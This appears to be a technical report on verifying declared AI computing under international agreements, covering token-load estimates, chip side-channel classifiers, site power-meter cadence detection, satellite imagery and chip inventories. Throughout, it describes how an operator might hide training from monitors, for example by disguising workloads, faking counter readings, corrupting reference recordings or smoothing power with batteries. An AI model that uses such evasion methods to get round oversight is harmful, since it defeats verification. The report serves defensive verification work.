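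If a typical user asks for 20 answers a day, with 500 tokens in each, the 50 MW site would need between 37 million and 370 million daily users. An operator that reports 200,000 users would have to explain most of the load some other way. A report of 50 million would fit the estimate, but only because the estimate spans a factor of ten.

The platform that Nixon and colleagues studied had 314,970 users and produced 2.5 trillion output tokens in a year, or about 6.9 billion a day. For its claim to be true, the hypothetical site would have to produce 54 to 540 times as many. The platform averaged about 22,000 output tokens per user per day, roughly twice the amount assumed above, and some of its heaviest users were probably automated programs. A verifier should therefore ask for token counts and treat the number of users as a rough guide.

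Several other assumptions could change the result a lot:

- **The chips may be smaller.** Alibaba's mixed fleet has about 2,800 GPUs per megawatt on Li's estimate, compared with 860 in this example.
- **The requests may be shorter.** Vercellino and colleagues calculate that a simulated 1 MW site could handle between 300 million and 1.42 billion prompts a day, depending on how busy it is. With the average answer length from Nixon and colleagues, the range assumed here allows only 18 million to 180 million.
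- **The service may be unpopular.** Because a chip with one user draws nearly as much power as a full one, a site with few users could honestly use a lot of electricity and produce very few tokens.

A service's revenue can also be checked against the cost of its computing. At the price in IREN's contract with Microsoft, about $1,100 per megawatt-hour, 50 MW of AI computing costs about $1.3 million a day, or $480 million a year. If the service reports annual revenue of $20 million, someone other than its customers must be paying the rest. That could be an investor who expects the service to grow, or a parent company that uses it in its own products. A revenue shortfall is a reason to ask who pays, but by itself it is weak evidence of training.

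Re-running a random sample of the logged requests would make the check much more precise, as it does for other declared work. But if the operator's reported tokens needed somewhere between 30 and 50 MW, the 20 MW in doubt would still be enough for a large training run. The operator would also have to show that the tokens went to customers, because generating them for reinforcement learning takes just as much energy.

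## Laboratory tests that identify the workload on a chip

A chip inventory often can't show what the chips are doing, so a verifier needs a way to test the workload itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) concluded that there was no straightforward way to tell whether an AI chip was training a model or doing something else, such as climate modelling. Three studies from 2026 have since come close to doing this on single chips and servers, though under laboratory conditions that favour the verifier.

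### What training does that inference does not

A training step has a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and a parameter update. Inference has only the forward pass, so a sensor has to detect signs of the other two to identify training.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training on a given number of tokens therefore takes about three times as much energy as running inference on them. But a training chip doesn't draw three times as much power, because an inference chip can process three times as many tokens in the same time. The amount of arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves from memory doesn't reliably distinguish training from inference either, because 101 of the 286 inference set-ups they tried on an H100 fell within the range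 for training.

Changes over time are more informative. During the parameter update, the chip mostly reads and rewrites stored values, so its arithmetic circuits are less busy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this produces a short dip in the chip's current, which was the most recognisable sign of training.

Kimpson notes that during inference, arithmetic speed limits a chip while it reads a prompt, and memory speed limits it while it generates the answer. A test trained on data from only one of these stages may misidentify the other.

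### Reading the chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters that software can read without slowing the chip's work. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second. The counters measured the chip's power draw, temperature and two clock speeds, how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, and how much data went in and out. None of them reveals the model or its training data.

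The study covers 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. There were 867 training runs and 352 inference runs. The other 185 included 65 runs of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining and 36 of rendering or video processing. Rahman and Tajdari used the readings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, and tested it on 30-second windows from runs it had not seen.

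The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. For comparison, calling every run "training" would have been right for 62% of them.

The 3.06% false-alarm rate is an average over different kinds of work. About two-thirds of the non-training runs were inference, so the rate reflects inference services more than rendering farms or supercomputers. It also applies to a single 30-second window on one chip. A verifier who watches a chip for a day gets 2,880 such windows, and about 88 of them would be false alarms at that rate. Requiring several flags in a row would remove many of these, but not those from an innocent program that looks like training throughout.

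The classifier's accuracy depends on which chips it was trained on. When it was trained on one data-centre chip model and tested on another, its accuracy was consistently above 90%. When it was trained on a consumer graphics card, its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50%. Training on eight of the nine chip models gave at least 99% accuracy on the ninth. A verifier should therefore collect examples from many kinds of chip, which seems feasible. But the ninth chip presumably ran mostly the same programs as the other eight, so this result doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be on new software.

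### Measuring the current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The probe is a coil that senses changes in the cable's current from the magnetic field around it. The researchers took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

They made 930 recordings this way, covering 17 language models (4 to 21 billion parameters), each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier first separates AI from other work, then training from inference. On models it had not learned from, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". With only 38,000 readings a second, it was right about 95% of the time, so a verifier could probably use cheaper equipment.

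The 97% comes from a fairly easy test. The non-AI workloads were an idle chip and basic operations repeated in a loop, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices, with no complete simulation, mining program or renderer. The inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the generation of answers. Every training recording contained at least one full parameter update, which a five-second sample from a real site might miss if the updates were further apart.

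Kimpson rebuilt the classifier from the published recordings, with a lower sampling rate and fewer measurements per window, and got 91% accuracy on the same data. Kimpson then tested two versions on new recordings from another H200. The version that had learned only from recordings of ordinary work flagged 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows as training, while the version that had also learned from recordings of disguised training flagged all of them. Teaching a classifier to detect disguised training can therefore cause many false alarms at honest inference services, and the verifier might not discover this until the classifier is in use.

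The two classifiers are less accurate on some disguised workloads. Their detection rates ranged from 43% to 100% for disguises missing from their training data. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At those speeds, the 29-day run on 10,000 chips from the earlier example would take 40 to 94 days, which would give the verifier more time to find it by other means.

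### Checking a declaration instead

Both classifiers try to recognise training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be difficult against a capable state, which may use different chips, software and models from those the verifier learned from. They suggest that inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, record the chips while they do permitted work, and later flag anything that departs from those recordings. The verifier would then not have to anticipate every form of hidden training. The operator would also have fewer ways to disguise hidden work, because it would have to look like the declared work and not merely unlike training.

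This access is temporary but intrusive. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a while, with limited contact with their home country, so that they can't pass on what they learn. The inspectors might not need to see sensitive data, though. A model should put much the same load on a chip whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity, so the operator could use harmless questions for the recording.

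Kimpson tested the idea on one H200 with a similar current probe, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson trained the software only on recordings of this work, and the software scored each new five-second window by how much it differed from the declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows in a separate set of recordings exceeded. An alarm started when three out of five consecutive windows were over the threshold.

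The test day included 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

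The chip was idle for almost all of those 8.8 hours. It ran inference for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in that time, but it is too short to rule out a rate of up to six an hour. The test day also included no prompt reading.

An alarm from this kind of monitor shows only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that performed every step of training but discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which may have an innocent explanation but has to be investigated.

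The better approach depends on the declared use. An inference service that runs a few models has a short list of permitted work, so checking the declaration looks practical. A supercomputer may run hundreds of programs, and a rental company may not know what its tenants will run next week, so every new program would need its own recording or would set off alarms. A classifier that recognises training suits these sites better, provided its training data included similar work. If a site openly trains models, neither method helps much to determine whether a run exceeded the permitted size.

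### Why the reference recording matters

The verifier uses recordings of permitted work as its reference, and problems with them can be easy or hard to notice. If the reference leaves out some declared work, the monitor raises constant alarms, which makes it useless but lets the verifier see that something is wrong. When Kimpson used a reference that contained only the generation of answers, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

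A reference that makes the monitor too tolerant is more dangerous. Kimpson tried leaving idle time out of the recordings used to train the software but keeping it in those used to set the threshold. The software then rated idle time as very unusual, which raised the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It also raised no false alarms, so on declared work it looked as good as a working monitor.

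The reference can also contain training if an operator runs some while the inspectors are recording. Kimpson found that even a small amount could keep the monitor from detecting training, again without raising alarms on declared work. The verifier therefore has to ensure that nothing else is running on the chip during the recording. The code access matters here because without it the verifier must rely on the operator's account of what the recordings show.

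A verifier can test whether a monitor detects training by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all the ordinary training, while the one that had missed every episode flagged only 0.17%. A monitor can pass this test and still miss hidden training that resembles the declared work more closely than ordinary training does. The known training should therefore include examples as hard to detect as any the verifier is worried about.

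The verifier should also record on several days. In an exploratory check, references made from about four minutes of one day's work flagged 11% of the rest of the same recording and 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A reference that covered several sessions flagged only 0.6% of the answer generation on the test day.

### Built-in counters or the verifier's own probe

A verifier can choose the sensor and the method separately. Kimpson's check used a probe, but a verifier could also compare a chip's counter readings with a declaration.

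| | Built-in counters | Verifier's probe |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | Nine measures, including power, temperature and memory use | Changes in the current to one chip |
| Readings per second | 1 in Rahman and Tajdari's tests | 200,000 in Kimpson's tests, about 10 million in Gargiulo and Kulp's |
| Extra equipment | None | A probe and recorder for each chip |
| Who controls the readings | The operator, unless special hardware protects them | The verifier, if the operator can't reach the probe |
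| Main blind spots | Fast changes between readings | Average power, and any current that bypasses the cable |

The main weakness of the counters is that the operator's software reads them, so an operator could invent the values, or replay old ones from permitted work while the chip trains a model. Rahman and Tajdari assume that this can't happen. They say that preventing it would require a way of reading the counters that the operator can't alter, a digital signature on the readings the chip sends out, and a guarantee that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

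An outside meter can provide a partial check on the power readings a chip reports. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's. Across 13 ordinary workloads, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall, on top of a fixed 76 watts for the rest of the computer. A verifier could use a comparison like this to catch invented power figures, but not false figures for temperature or memory use.

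Even power counters that nobody has tampered with miss much of a chip's power use. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and found that the power sensor in the A100 and H100 covers only a quarter of the running time. On an A100, the same short program could give readings from 80 to 200 watts. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chips provide a new power value only about ten times a second. This matters little for averages over 30 seconds, but it makes a dip lasting a fraction of a second easy to miss.

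A probe can record that dip, and the operator's software can't change what it records. However, the kind of probe used in these studies can't measure a steady current, so it doesn't give the total energy. A verifier would need another meter to calculate how much undeclared work a site could have run. Kimpson's probe also missed the current that the chip draws through the slot it plugs into. In many large AI servers, the chips sit on a shared board and have no separate power cable, so the verifier would have to measure somewhere else.

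A verifier also has to protect a probe from tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists meters among the parts an operator might attack to falsify measurements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that external sensors could be fitted to existing chips, but that someone still has to design tamper-proof enclosures for the servers. It says security features inside the chips could give the fullest view, though operators might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. For the next few years, a probe with inspectors on site seems the more realistic option where a state will accept it. Counters could be enough for a rental company checking its own tenants, because the company controls the machines.

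### What carries over to a real site

All three studies were small-scale. Rahman and Tajdari used single servers with up to eight GPUs, and the other two studies used one chip each. The model in Kimpson's tests had 168 million parameters, about one six-hundredth as many as the 100-billion-parameter model in the Frontier example. Large training runs involve constant communication between servers. Rahman and Tajdari expect this to make training easier to recognise, which is plausible, but they have not tested it.

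The tests also left out the most important cover explanations. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users among the gaps in their data, and Kimpson's declared work came from a single small model. A real service might run dozens of models with demand that changes hourly. The scientific runs included Fourier transforms and simulations of interacting particles, but nobody tested a large synchronised climate simulation, which is probably the innocent workload most like training. All the chips tested were made by Nvidia, while the supercomputers El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora use chips from other makers.

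A correct result for one chip can also be misleading about the site as a whole. In the reinforcement-learning run described earlier, a perfect classifier would label most of the chips "inference", even though their output was used for training.

False alarms would be a serious problem at a large site. At the rate in Kimpson's test, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore alarms on isolated chips, since a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once. But an innocent program running on thousands of chips could do the same.

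The verifier may not need to monitor every chip. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips were training a model, a verifier who probed 44 chips at random would have a 99% chance of probing at least one of them.

1 − 0.9^44 = 0.99

A run that used only 1% of the chips would require about 460 probes for the same chance, still far fewer than 10,000. This assumes that the operator can't tell which chips the verifier is monitoring, and that the verifier can tell a single correct detection from the false alarms. If the sample includes several training chips, the verifier could also check whether their current dips at the same moment, as it should if they are working on the same model.

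Someone would still have to install the probes inside the building and guard them. A meter on the site's power feed would need much less access, but it would measure only the combined current of thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues have tested detection at that level only in simulation.

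## Simulated and measured power at the level of a whole site

A meter on a site's power feed loses most of the detail about individual chips, but it can still detect the rhythm of a training run's iterations because all the chips produce it at the same time.

### Why synchronised chips show up at the meter

Chips used for training draw much more power while computing than while exchanging results, so the whole site's draw drops when thousands of them switch from computing to exchanging results at the same time. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating.

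The timing of the chips' power swings matters as much as their size. Suppose 10,000 chips each vary by 300 watts. If they vary in step, the total varies by 3 MW. If they vary independently, most of the ups and downs cancel, and the typical variation grows only with the square root of the number of chips. The total then varies by about 100 × 300 watts, or 30 kW, a hundredth as much.

During inference, variations in the power draw of individual servers should mostly cancel out across a site, because the mix of requests on each server keeps changing and servers running separate copies of a model don't need to wait for each other.

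Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the training cycle into a simple model, which they built to study whether AI data centres could destabilise the grid. Each cycle has two phases:

power while computing = P

power while exchanging results = (1 − d) × P

The computing phase takes up a share r of each cycle, and power falls by a fraction d for the rest. Ko and Zhu use 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second, r between 0.55 and 0.8, and an average d of 0.3. They also vary the length of each cycle and the power in each phase slightly at random. For a run that draws 40 MW while computing, with one cycle per second, r = 0.7 and d = 0.3, the model gives 0.7 seconds at 40 MW and 0.3 seconds at 28 MW. The average is 36.4 MW, and the swing is 12 MW.

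The size of the drop is uncertain. Ko and Zhu's 30% is far below Jensen and colleagues' 80%, perhaps partly because developers can overlap the exchange with computing. Ko and Zhu could not compare their model with real site data, which companies keep secret. But they found it looked similar to public power traces, and researchers at Amazon's cloud business and Meta told them it matched their experience.

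### Following a cadence that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues, whose limit on undeclared computing used only total energy, also designed a detector that looks for the cadence. The simplest approach, looking for a sharp peak at one frequency, works poorly because a real cadence drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so a single overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours.

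Their detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers also search for a faint tone whose pitch changes. It has five steps:

1. Take five minutes of power readings, subtract the average, and cut them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. Calculate the spectrum of each frame, meaning how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 of a cycle per second apart, which gives 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
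3. Divide each bin by the median bin in the same frame and take the natural logarithm. A bin 20 times as strong as the median scores 3.0, and a typical bin scores about zero.
4. Find the path through the frames, with one bin in each, that has the highest total score after subtracting 1 for every bin that the path moves up or down.
5. Divide that total by 36, and flag the site if the result is above a threshold.

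The penalty in step 4 lets the path follow a drifting cadence but stops it from jumping to whichever bin is strongest in each frame. The detector finds a best path even in pure noise, so an innocent site's score isn't zero. In one example with inference, the score was 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 five-minute recordings of a data centre dominated by one training run, and 200 of a data centre dominated by inference. Smaller training jobs made up the remaining tenth of the computing load in both cases. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the inference recordings. It then caught every training run when the run's cadence drifted moderately, and 96% when the drift was most severe. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs whose cadence didn't drift, but only 23% at a moderate drift of 0.4 cycles per second.

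The 1% false-alarm rate comes from two recordings out of 200, so the true rate could easily be 2%. Even at 1%, a verifier who tests a site every five minutes would get about three false alarms a day, so the verifier needs a way to combine the results.

Kimpson and colleagues do this by comparing each new score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from sites where inference is the main load. If p is roughly the share of those windows that scored at least as high, the new window gets a factor of

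1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The verifier multiplies the factors as the windows arrive and flags the site when the product passes 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, so two of them, or ten minutes of data, are enough to flag the site. An innocent window with a middling score has a factor of about 0.7, which lowers the product. Over 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, this test raised three false alarms.

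When the simulated operator tried to hide the pattern, the most effective method escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the longer test still detected at least 87% of runs within a day. In small-scale training, the methods that hid the pattern best needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

### What the meter has to record

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. In the simulations, its detection rate fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% when each reading was averaged over a full second.

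Averaging does so much damage because a reading that covers one whole cycle includes both the high and the low phase, and the swing cancels out. For a smooth oscillation of f cycles per second, averaging over τ seconds multiplies the size of the swing by

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

If power swings once per second, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, and averaging over a full second removes it. A 15-minute average leaves less than 0.04%, so the 12 MW swing in the earlier example would shrink to under 5 kW at a site that draws 36 MW.

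Two readings a second may also be too few. At that rate, a cadence faster than one cycle per second appears in the data at a false, lower frequency. The detector can still find it there, but many real meters filter out these faster cadences before taking a reading. With a sharp filter, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the detector's whole range. Ten a second would leave a reasonable margin.

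Most existing power data fall far short of this. Utilities compare planned with actual use in intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025).

| Power data | Time between readings | Can it show a one-second cadence? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | One month | No |
| Utility scheduling data | 5 to 15 minutes | No |
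| Whole-site profiles simulated by Vercellino and colleagues | 1 minute | No |
| Training measurements used by Newkirk and colleagues | 5 minutes or about 2 seconds | No |
| Server measurements by Vercellino and colleagues | 0.1 seconds | Yes |
| Dedicated site meter | 0.5 seconds or less | Yes, in simulation |

### How much of this anyone has measured

Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector only on simulated power. They simulated training with Ko and Zhu's model, adding drift. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of it from published descriptions of how serving software works. They chose the size of its fluctuations themselves and have not compared it with measured power. However, they tried to make the task hard by treating the whole service as a single server, which ignores how fluctuations from independent servers partly cancel.

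But they built their simulated inference without a regular cycle. The result is good evidence that the detector can pick out a drifting cycle from irregular noise. The simulations can't show whether the power of a real inference service is that irregular.

The available measurements support the training half of the model. Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, published power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 servers. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, a range that contains the narrower one the detector searches. They also report that power swings within one data centre can reach tens of megawatts, and that the time between drops ranges from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the job.

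That range is a problem for a detector that starts at 0.3 cycles per second. In the rack power trace that Jensen and colleagues used for their tests, the largest dips came about every 22 seconds. The detector might still find the faster variation in such a trace, but it would miss these dips, which are the most obvious pattern. A verifier could extend the search to slower cycles by using longer frames.

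Vercellino and colleagues measured the power of up to 16 servers, each with four H100 chips, while they fine-tuned a language model (trained an existing model further on new data). The power rose and fell as the chips alternated between computing and exchanging data. Its standard deviation grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the servers work in step. If they were independent, going from 2 to 16 servers would have increased the standard deviation by a factor of 2.8 instead of 8. However, the standard deviation was calculated over the whole session, so it includes slow changes such as start-up as well as the alternation.

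Slow changes in power can be large. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers, power ranged from about 12 kW to 48 kW. They attribute the widest swings mainly to pauses in training to test the model by generating images. A verifier who saw only the size of these swings might mistake them for the cadence.

Vercellino and colleagues measured inference on one server at a time. The server's power levelled off at about 2.8 kW, with sudden drops during the test. These drops fit the idea that inference draws power irregularly, but measurements of single servers can't show how well the fluctuations of thousands of servers cancel out. The readings also came from sensors in the chips and processors, so they exclude cooling and losses in the power equipment.

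None of these studies recorded the same training run at both the chips and the site's meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan such an experiment but do not yet have the hardware for it. Until someone runs one, the detection rate at a real site remains a prediction.

### Innocent loads with a regular cycle

The detector finds a regular cycle in the power, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several loads that have a similar cycle but are not training. They also gave the verifier three tests that each combined several features of the power trace. These tests separated training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they also labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each innocent load as training.

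One of these loads was a non-AI program that alternated between heavy and light computing. The tests unsurprisingly flagged it, because the simulation modeled it as the training signal with gentler transitions. More importantly, if two computations produce the same power trace, no analysis of that trace can tell them apart, however good the meter is.

Inference can also become periodic. In another of the simulated loads, requests arrived in regular waves, a little less than once a second. Kimpson and colleagues also mention, but did not simulate, batch inference, in which a company runs a model over a large set of stored inputs, and groups of servers that only process prompts. Either could repeat the same sequence of computing and data transfer many times. Batch work is common, as the Alibaba records showed, but it is unclear how often a large site would run either kind of work in step.

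A third cause is the hardware that controls a chip's power. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second that appeared whenever the load varied. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips are presumably not synchronised. With 10,000 chips, the oscillation should be about a hundred times weaker relative to a synchronised training run than it is on one chip, though nobody has checked this on a large cluster.

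These loads make the 1% false-alarm rate misleading for some sites. A service with irregular requests might fail 1% of its five-minute tests, while an honest site with a strong regular cycle could fail nearly all of them. The longer test could flag such a site within minutes and never clear it, because a machine that repeats the same cycle all day can cause the same false alarm in every window.

Gravitational-wave observatories have a similar problem with their own equipment, and they keep a list of the signal frequencies it is known to produce. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could make such a list for each site, which would require access to study the hardware. A flagged operator could also offer to re-run the declared job so that the verifier can compare its power cycle with the one recorded at the meter. If doubt remains, the verifier could ask to put current probes on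 a sample of chips.

### Simulations, mines and rendering farms

The studies of site power compared training mainly with inference. None of them metered the power of a large scientific simulation, a cryptocurrency mine or a rendering farm, so what follows is based on how these computations work.

A large simulation is the most likely to trigger the detector, because its chips also work in step. Whether its cycle falls in the detector's range depends on the program. Suppose a climate model simulates one year per day, which is 365 times as fast as real time. If each time step covers 20 simulated seconds, the model runs about 18 steps per second, well above the range. But many climate models do some demanding calculations less often, such as those for sunlight and heat radiation. If the model does these every 15 simulated minutes, they recur every 2.5 real seconds, or 0.4 times per second, which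 is inside the range.

The size of the swing would depend on how much the chips' power use varies over the cycle, which differs between programs. A research laboratory with a fast power meter could measure this fairly easily by recording power use while its most common programs run.

A Bitcoin mine's power draw should look very different, because nothing synchronizes its machines from one second to the next, so their variations should cancel out. The machines may all switch to new work when someone on the network finds a block, but that happens too rarely and irregularly to produce a repeating pattern. Frames take different lengths of time to render, so I expect the variations in a rendering farm to cancel out as well.

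If these expectations are right, the same result is stronger evidence at some sites than at others. A strong one-second cadence at a declared mine would be hard to reconcile with mining, but at a supercomputer it might only mean that a large simulation was running. Metering is therefore a better test of a declaration of mining or rendering than of a declaration of research.

### Equipment that protects the grid

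The power swings that help a verifier are a problem for utilities. Generators can take minutes to change their output, and a load that varies at the wrong frequency can cause growing oscillations in parts of the grid. Choukse and colleagues describe an incident in January 2019 in which a faulty power plant in Florida swung by about 200 MW, and the oscillations stopped only when the operators took it out of service. A large training job could cause larger swings. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that utilities have begun to treat such oscillations as a reliability concern.

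Utilities can therefore limit how much a data centre's load may vary. In an example from Choukse and colleagues, the limit applies to all frequencies from 0.1 to 20 cycles per second, including every frequency the detector searches. An operator under such a limit must weaken the cadence even if it has nothing to hide.

Operators can smooth power swings in several ways. Choukse and colleagues tested software that gives the chips extra work whenever their activity drops, which reduced training performance by less than 5% but wasted energy. NVIDIA has built smoothing into its GB200 hardware, which can limit how fast the power changes and keep it above a set minimum. Other operators may use batteries, either in the racks or at the substation. Jensen and colleagues built a 10 kW rack system with filters and a battery that turned a sudden 80% drop in power into a gradual change over tens of seconds,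 without changes to the training software.

Batteries could greatly shrink the verifier's signal. If they spread each change in the earlier 40 MW example over about ten seconds, the 12 MW swing would fall to roughly 0.25 MW, or 0.7% of the site's average load. The cadence might still be detectable, because the batteries would also shrink the irregular fluctuations around it. Meter sensitivity would then matter more than it does in the simulations, where meter noise has almost no effect.

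Kimpson and colleagues tested only part of this. The detection rate hardly changed when the power equipment removed half of the swing near the cadence, but it fell to between 45% and 63% when the equipment removed 90% or more at around one cycle per second. They did not simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load completely, but they accept that it would erase the signal at a meter on the grid side.

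The utility may have required the smoothing equipment, so its presence is not evidence of concealment. But a site with such equipment could be training a model openly and still show no cadence at its grid connection. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) likewise describes how converters, energy storage and cooling equipment all shape the load that the utility sees. A verifier therefore needs to know what equipment lies between the chips and the meter before treating a missing cadence as a sign of innocence.

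A meter between the battery and the computers can solve much of this problem, because the power there still has its full swing. A meter on the battery itself would also work, because the battery can only flatten the load by charging and discharging at the cadence of the swings. If the site has one large battery at the substation, either option needs only one more meter, outside the computer halls. If each rack has its own battery, the meters have to go inside the racks, and the verifier needs nearly as much access as for probes on the chips.

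## Chip inventories, imagery and inspection

A power reading is easier to interpret if the verifier knows which chips are drawing the power. Satellite images, sales records and chip registries offer some evidence without anyone entering the building, but establishing what is in the racks requires an inspection.

### What satellite images show

The research institute Epoch AI maps large AI data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can identify such features at a resolution of 50 cm per pixel, but needs better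 than 30 cm to see the small fans on an air-cooled chiller. Substations look different from country to country, and in hot places such as the United Arab Emirates they may be indoors.

Cooling equipment is the best visible guide to a site's power. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. For example, one building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

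Epoch AI expects its estimate of the power used by a site's computers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 50 MW probably draws between 36 and 70 MW at its peak. Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

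Pilz and Heim argued in 2024 that analysts can't easily determine the number or type of chips from satellite images, or even how much power the chips use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the chips aren't visible, but defends imagery as a way to check construction progress and roughly estimate capacity.

Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the site's owner and opening date. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. This is reasonable for mapping known AI data centres, but it cannot test a cover explanation because it assumes that the site holds AI chips. Chip type also greatly affects how much computing a site gets from its power. On Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 83% of the computer power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis but only 55% of its computing capacity.

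### Why small sites are harder to find

Smaller data centres are harder to recognise by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container and uses ordinary air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

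A small test supports this. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies satellite images as data centres or other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate, because even a program that finds half of all small data centres would miss four in a row one time in 16. An intelligence agency might also do better than this one open-source project.

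These estimates apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they don't think a verifier could fully rule out even a site that large if someone were deliberately hiding it.

### How much AI computing has a known location

Koopmanschap and Barten reported in 2026 that Epoch AI had identified sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. The 15% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which described 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered by late 2025. If the 20.2 million figure is also in H100-equivalents, those sites held about 12% of that total.

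Coverage has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates it at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. By 6 November the estimate was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%, and by the end of the month the database included 99 sites. That interval means the share at other locations could be from 22% to 70%, and much of its width presumably comes from uncertainty about the world total.

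A site's absence from the database is not suspicious, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Its coverage outside the United States is improving. In November it published an analysis of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which it estimates has a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of that of Colossus 2.

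### Following the chips from factory to owner

Sales records account for more chips than satellite images do. Koopmanschap and Barten say Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. By Epoch AI's measure of computing capacity, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

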